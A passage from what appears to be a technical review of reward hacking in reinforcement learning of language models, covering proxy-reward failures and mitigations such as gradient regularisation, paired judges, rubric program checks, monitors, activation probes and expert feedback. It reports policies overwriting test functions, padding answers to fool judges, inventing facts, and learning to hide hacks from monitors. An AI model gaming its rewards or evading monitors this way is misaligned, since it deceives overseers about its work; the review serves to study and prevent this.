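| Environment | What the proxy gets wrong | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 |
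| Chat assistant | Uses a smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where every plant looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Earlier researchers had used most of these environments to study reward hacking, so the failure rate of five out of five isn't typical. According to Skalse and colleagues, a broader study by Pan and colleagues found hacking with five of nine hand-made proxies.

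Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

The gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. If the new policy spends all its time on behaviour that took up 1% of the base policy's time, χ² is 99. With r at 0.9, the proxy reward must then rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. A high correlation measured under the base policy is therefore reassuring only while the new policy behaves much like the base policy.

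### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy within that range, but whether it can do so depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls very quickly with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls slowly.

Suppose an error adds t = 10,000 points to the scores of certain otherwise average answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by 100 points. The KL divergence this requires depends on how often the reference model gives answers with errors of size t in their scores.

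| Probability of an error of size t | For t = 10,000 | KL divergence when the policy does it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Light tail: e^(−t) | e^(−10,000) | About 100 |
| Heavy tail: 1/t² | 1 in 100 million | About 0.13 |

A penalty coefficient of β = 1 cancels the gain when the tail is light. With the heavy tail, the policy gains 100 points of proxy reward for almost no penalty, while 99% of its answers stay the same and its true reward doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach unlimited proxy reward this way without being any more useful than the model they started from.

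The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but the researchers warn that future sources of reward may not. Light tails also don't protect against ordinary overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed with learned reward models. A test result or a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't contain an error of 10,000 points, but a reward computed by code can. For example, a reward of 1 divided by a robot's distance from an object grows without limit as the distance approaches zero.

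### When random rewards raise scores

Bad rewards can also appear to improve a policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

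Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Each answer's advantage is zero on average, so the updates should cancel out. The gains from training on random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

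Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. They argue that clipping reinforces the model's existing behaviour, in this case a useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

Another explanation for the gains from meaningless rewards is that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because its own training questions don't appear among Qwen's listed sources,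 but the model could still have memorised the test questions.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores. The measured starting accuracy was therefore probably too low, which may explain some of the gain.

Memorised answers can't easily explain the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens that contain no questions to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the instruction prompts abilities the model already has, and some of the random updates make those abilities easier to use.

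A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A convincing test therefore needs a run with random rewards for comparison, models from more than one family, and a benchmark newer than the models.

This affects TTRL's majority-voting results, some of which came from the same model and benchmark. TTRL also worked with a Llama-based model, so the whole improvement is less likely to have come from this effect.

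### Are model-made rewards riskier than human feedback?

The argument that they are has three premises:

1. A model's errors are systematic, so they don't average out.
2. The policy shares many of these errors, because both models learned from similar data.
3. The policy can query the model without limit, so training will eventually find the errors.

If all three hold, a policy should exploit a model-made reward sooner than it would exploit human feedback, and the problem is less likely to show in the reward.

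Plenty of evidence shows that test suites and judges make systematic errors. Human errors aren't purely random either, since people tend to favour long and fluent answers, so human feedback differs from these proxies in degree.

The evidence for shared errors is thinner. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. All the language models matched the human labels on only 70% to 74% of summaries. For a yes-or-no question, these figures imply that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both wrong about 22% of the time. Independent errors would have coincided about 8% of the time.

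Some of those labels may be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are. The result shows that judges can share errors, but it doesn't show that a policy shares errors with its judge, because neither model was training on the other's verdicts. Shared errors between a policy and its judge seem most likely when the two models are closely related. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, includes a method that uses an earlier version of the policy to label the preferences.

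A policy can query a foundation model for rewards without limit, but the same is true in ordinary RLHF, because the policy gets its rewards from a reward model and not directly from people. Gao and colleagues' experiment simulates this arrangement. Human feedback has an advantage here only if people keep judging new answers as the policy changes.

People can also be fooled. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* lists more ordinary limits on human judgement, such as fatigue, inconsistency and not being able to see everything that matters.

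Model judges have practical advantages too. Developers can test one on thousands of planted errors before training, as Lyu and colleagues did, and correct its instructions the same day. New labels are also cheap. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times over the same total distance d would raise the true reward by b × d × log k. Gao and colleagues assumed that a and b stay constant and that the distances add up, and they didn't test the prediction.

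Retraining a reward model on new labels can fix its errors in predicting the labeller's judgments, but not errors in the judgments themselves. A judge that can't tell a real theorem from an invented one will make the same mistake in every new batch. Correcting that mistake requires information from another source, though a small amount may be enough. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (2025) gives conditions under which plentiful proxy labels provably help a model learn from a small amount of expert data, as might be available in medicine or law.

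*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the most direct comparison so far, found that people liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. This is evidence against a large difference after a normal amount of training, but the argument about risk concerns much stronger optimisation. To test that argument, researchers would need to train matched policies on human and AI labels until both got worse, with people judging the answers throughout, and see which policy peaked first.

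## Methods that limit reward hacking

Potential-based shaping, auditing a judge before training, and stopping at an early warning sign all reduce the harm a faulty reward can do. Developers can also change how the policy learns, how judges score its answers, what happens to suspicious attempts, and how often the reward is updated.

### Steering away from steep rewards

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference model, but Gao and colleagues found that it had little more effect than stopping training early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows the policy to move further from the reference model but steers it away from solutions where small changes to its parameters cause large changes in reward.

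The gradient is the list of slopes that tells a training algorithm how to adjust each of the model's weights. Its size measures how steeply the reward rises. Gradient regularisation subtracts a cost for steepness:

objective = average proxy reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

Suppose a model has only one weight, and the average reward has two peaks. In the table, x is the distance from the top of each peak, and γ is 0.01.

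| | Broad peak | Narrow peak |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at distance x | 10 − x²/2 | 11 − 50x² |
| Reward at x = 0.1 | 9.995 | 10.5 |
| Steepness at x = 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Reward after the penalty | 9.995 | 9.5 |

The narrow peak is higher, but the penalty favors the broad one. The slope is zero at the top of either peak, so the penalty disappears there. The method therefore works by penalizing the climb up steep peaks.

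Steep peaks in a judge's scores are suspicious because the true reward shouldn't change much between answers that mean nearly the same thing. If a judge gives one answer a 1 and the same answer with extra brackets a 5, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues proved a version of this argument for actions that vary continuously. Language models choose between separate tokens, so the support for using the method on them is mainly experimental.

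### When a small judge marks mathematics

In one of these experiments, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model of the same size, which was given the correct answers, scored the policy's answers from 1 to 5. In comparison runs, a program checked the answers instead. The policy's accuracy was 37.5% before training, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

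| Limit on the policy | Trained with the judge | Trained with the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Training against the judge with no limit almost destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The gradient also grew as the hacking began, so monitoring its size might help detect hacking.

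Gradient regularisation made the weak judge far more usable, but the program was a better source of reward even with no limit on the policy. The figures for this policy come from single runs, but three runs with the smaller policy gave the same order under the judge, with average accuracies of 20.7%, 24.2% and 41.0%.

Gradient regularisation also helped with a learned reward model. A 3-billion-parameter policy's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. However, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the final answers, so the policy may partly have learned to match that model's preferences.

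Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy makes a KL penalty less restrictive. On a summarisation task, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, although one of the four models tested did not improve. With the most accurate of three reward models, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

Gradient regularisation could lead the policy towards wrong answers if the reward is high and flat across many of them, as when a judge gives high marks to nearly every long answer. The gradient would stay small, so monitoring its size wouldn't reveal the problem. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this but warn that it could happen.

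### Using two judges and their disagreement

A second judge can expose some of the first one's mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science rubrics, changing only the judge between runs. The model's HealthBench score was 0.257 before training and ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 after training with five different judges.

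Their method, RaRE, combines two judges that each rate an answer from 1 to 5. As in the Google study of AI feedback, each judge's score is an average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities. RaRE also calculates the variance, which is larger when the judge is unsure. Each judge then gets this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose judge A assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, while judge B splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. B's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so B gets a weight of 0.5 and A gets a weight of 1. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or 3.67, slightly above the plain average of 3.5.

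If the two averages differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), RaRE gives the answer the mean reward of the others in its GRPO group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on training. If B had been certain of a 2, the gap would have been 2 points and RaRE would have ignored the answer.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, RaRE scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.338 and 0.339 for each judge alone. Without the rule for disagreements, the score was 0.330, below either judge alone. A plain average of two judges did no better than a good single judge. Averaging DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a score of 0.307, between their individual scores of 0.338 and 0.296.

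These gains may not be easy to reproduce. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the best disagreement limit scored 0.330, but a slightly lower limit scored 0.301 and a slightly higher one 0.273, both worse than the 0.314 from keeping every answer. Liu and colleagues chose the limit on questions from the same benchmark as the final comparison. On GPQA Diamond, where they kept the questions for choosing the limit separate from those for the final comparison, RaRE scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

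GPT-4o-mini was also the HealthBench grader, but RaRE still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. Its lead therefore didn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading, though all the judges could still share a bias. For example, two judges that both favour long answers won't disagree about them. Ignoring disagreements can also discard a case where only one judge correctly flags a dangerous recommendation.

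A direct penalty can be enough to limit a known bias such as length. When GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, 42.9% of the trained policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. A length penalty cut this share to 0.2% and raised the HealthBench score on the subset from 0.296 to 0.314.

### Letting a program check part of a rubric

Some rubric criteria have exact answers even when the whole task doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these criteria from those that need judgement. Their method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images.

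Suppose a question asks what time a station clock shows, and the correct answer is 10:25. A language model extracts the time from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with 10:25. The extractor isn't given the correct time, because it might copy that time instead of reporting what the policy wrote. A judge assesses criteria such as whether an explanation makes sense. It is given a written reference but not the image, because it might otherwise read the clock itself and credit the policy with an answer the policy never gave.

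RLR³ also stops minor strengths from making up for a serious failure. The total reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. This rule depends on labelling the criteria well. Both of the invented answers to the bicarbonate question would score zero, because each misses a criterion weighted as essential in the published rubric. The safer answer would score higher only if the formula were optional in the rubric.

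To test the checks, Yu and colleagues made four kinds of bad answers, 250 of each. The table shows the percentage of undeserved credit under the full method and two weaker versions.

| Bad answer | Full method | Correct values visible | No program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the question but gives no final answer | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
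| Written to fool the reward model | 18.0 | 22.4 | 21.2 |

On ordinary answers, all three versions were 94.6% to 95.3% accurate, and the version without the program check scored highest. Testing only on ordinary answers would have missed the benefit of stronger checks. But the full method still gave undeserved credit to 18% of answers designed to fool it, so a policy would still have many errors to exploit.

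Across three training sets, policies trained with RLR³ averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies rewarded only for the final answer. Part of this gain could come from rewarding more aspects of an answer rather than from checking them more reliably. The rubrics also stay fixed during training, so better checking can't make up for an important requirement that the models left out when writing them.

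For web pages, the Qwen team uses a judge that operates the finished page in a live browser. *The Verification Horizon* reports that this judge resists reward hacking through longer code, which works on judges that read the source code.

### Penalising hacks during training

When a monitor like the Qwen team's flags an attempt, the training algorithm can subtract a penalty or discard the attempt (screening). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares these options using Qwen3-4B. In the main task, the model could earn the reward for a programming problem by overwriting the function that runs the tests.

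The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A language-model judge read the answer, while a probe, which is a small classifier, read the policy's internal activations, the numbers the policy computes while writing. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking.

A calculation shows why even a good monitor can fail. In this task, code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and the penalty is 3. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, the average rewards are:

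- hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- honest work with a 35% success rate: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward on average here, but hacking earns more if the success rate of honest work falls below 20%. This fits the results of runs without a monitor on two problem sets. All runs ended in hacking on the standard set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where it initially solved 49%.

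Real monitors did worse than this calculation suggests, because their errors follow patterns. Artificial monitors with random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of the results of training. Four judges were about equally accurate beforehand, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems without hacking, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

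Penalizing a policy when a monitor detects reward hacking can teach it to hide the hacking instead of stopping, and the risk grows as the penalty makes up more of the reward.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They used easier problems, chose a more capable judge, and made the monitors flag more attempts, which also produced more false alarms. For the probe, they used screening instead of a penalty. The table shows the percentage-point drop in the hacking rate with each improved monitor, compared with no monitor.

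| Task | Form of hacking | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | 23.2 | 22.4 |
| Biographies | Inventing facts to add detail | 86.2 | 9 |

In medical chat, hacking fell to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. For biographies, the judge eliminated hacking, but the probe barely helped. The probe detected only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during the policy's training, although it had detected 68% of the examples in its own training data.

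The researchers knew what each loophole was and could measure how often the policy used it. A developer facing an unknown hack would find it harder to choose a threshold or notice that a monitor had stopped working.

### Scoring shortcuts inside the model

Wu and Tang looked for a way to detect reward hacking without labelled examples of it. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence in each pair describing someone taking a shortcut and the other describing someone doing the job properly. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut direction". Attempts in which the model rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction than honest attempts.

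Their method, Advantage Modification, reduces the reward of any attempt whose shortcut score is above its group's average:

new reward = reward × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Successfully rewriting the tests earns a reward of 3.5. When z = 1, setting α to 1 reduces this to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for honest code that runs but fails the tests. Setting α to 2 reduces it to −1.62, so hacking earns less than honest code that fails. This may be why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when α was doubled.

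| | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, no intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Hacking, penalty from a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Hacking, Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| Problems solved honestly, no intervention | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Problems solved honestly, Advantage Modification | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Problems solved honestly, trained without the loophole | 15.2% | 6.8% |

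The method recovered much of the lost ability, but both models still hacked often. It also removes the reward from honest solutions with above-average shortcut scores, which could discourage good work. Wu and Tang tested it only on hacks that rewrite the tests, and restricting access to the tests is a simpler way to prevent those. A signal from inside the model would be more useful for hacks that permissions can't block, such as writing a misleading answer.

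### Updating the reward as the policy changes

The Qwen team claim that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy becomes more capable, so the verifier has to develop along with it. A stronger policy can exploit errors in the verifier that a weaker one couldn't. A reward can also stop being useful without being hacked, because once every answer passes, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

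The claim is too strong as a general rule. A program that compares a number with the correct answer doesn't become less accurate when the policy improves, and harder questions can restore the differences between answers. The claim is more convincing for open-ended work, where new behaviour can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down. The team updated their monitor during training but compared it only with using no monitor, so we don't know how much the updates contributed.

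Automatic updates can also make a judge worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the evaluation program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the average rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

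Wahi prevents a model's approval from overriding simple mechanical checks. He also plants test cases that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. His system rewrites prompts instead of training a policy, but a pipeline that updates its own reward model could fail in the same way.

### Written feedback from an expert

Experts can supply information that the judge lacks, but they can't read every answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much occasional expert feedback could help. One copy of Qwen3-8B was the policy and wrote short stories, another served as the proxy judge, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert.

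The policy trains against the proxy for a while and then writes a new set of stories. The expert writes an assessment of each story and gives it a score. The proxy learns from these assessments, and training continues with the updated proxy.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' average by 39 points out of 100, but took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table shows how much of that gain other methods achieved.

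| How the proxy learned from the expert | Share of the 39-point gain | Saving in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | Not comparable |
| Revised rubrics | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on written assessments, less data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on written assessments, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The expert model rewrote the rubric four times using recent stories, but the first rewrite produced almost all the improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a judge, changing the judge's instructions is no longer a sufficient correction. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, and revising the rubric did no better than keeping the original instructions. Fine-tuning the proxy achieved the full gain in this task with a tenth of the assessments.

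The expert's written comments mattered more than its scores. A proxy trained only on scores began to fail within 200 steps of every update, even when it had as much data as the most successful version. A proxy trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both. Comments show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, which can't be determined from a score of 60.

Even with twenty times fewer assessments, the stories still require roughly 7,500. At 15 minutes each, these would take a person about 1,875 hours, or around a year of full-time work. The same model also acted as both expert and final grader, so the experiment shows that a proxy can learn one assessor's standards, but not that people would prefer the stories.

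### What each method costs

| Method | Extra computation | Human work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Running a frozen reference model on every answer | Trusted scores for choosing the penalty's strength |
| Gradient regularisation | A second gradient calculation | Trusted scores for choosing the penalty's strength |
| Two judges | Another judge call for every answer | Rubrics, and trusted scores for setting the disagreement limit |
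| Program checks within a rubric | Extraction and judging for every answer, plus training the reward model | Reference answers and a review of the criteria |
| Monitor | A judge call or a small probe for every attempt | A description of unwanted behaviour, and checks for missed hacks and false alarms |
| Shortcut score | Little, because the policy already computes the activations | Pairs of contrasting sentences |
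| Expert feedback | Retraining the reward model at intervals | Thousands of written assessments |

Gradient regularisation adds little time to training when generating answers takes up most of each step. In one mathematics run, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer. A second judge would add far more overhead at scale, with another 9.2 million calls in a run the size of DeepSeekMath's.

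The methods that take the least effort add no information about what people want. It therefore makes sense to put human effort into reference answers, better criteria and expert feedback, and to use the low-effort methods to protect the resulting reward from hacking.
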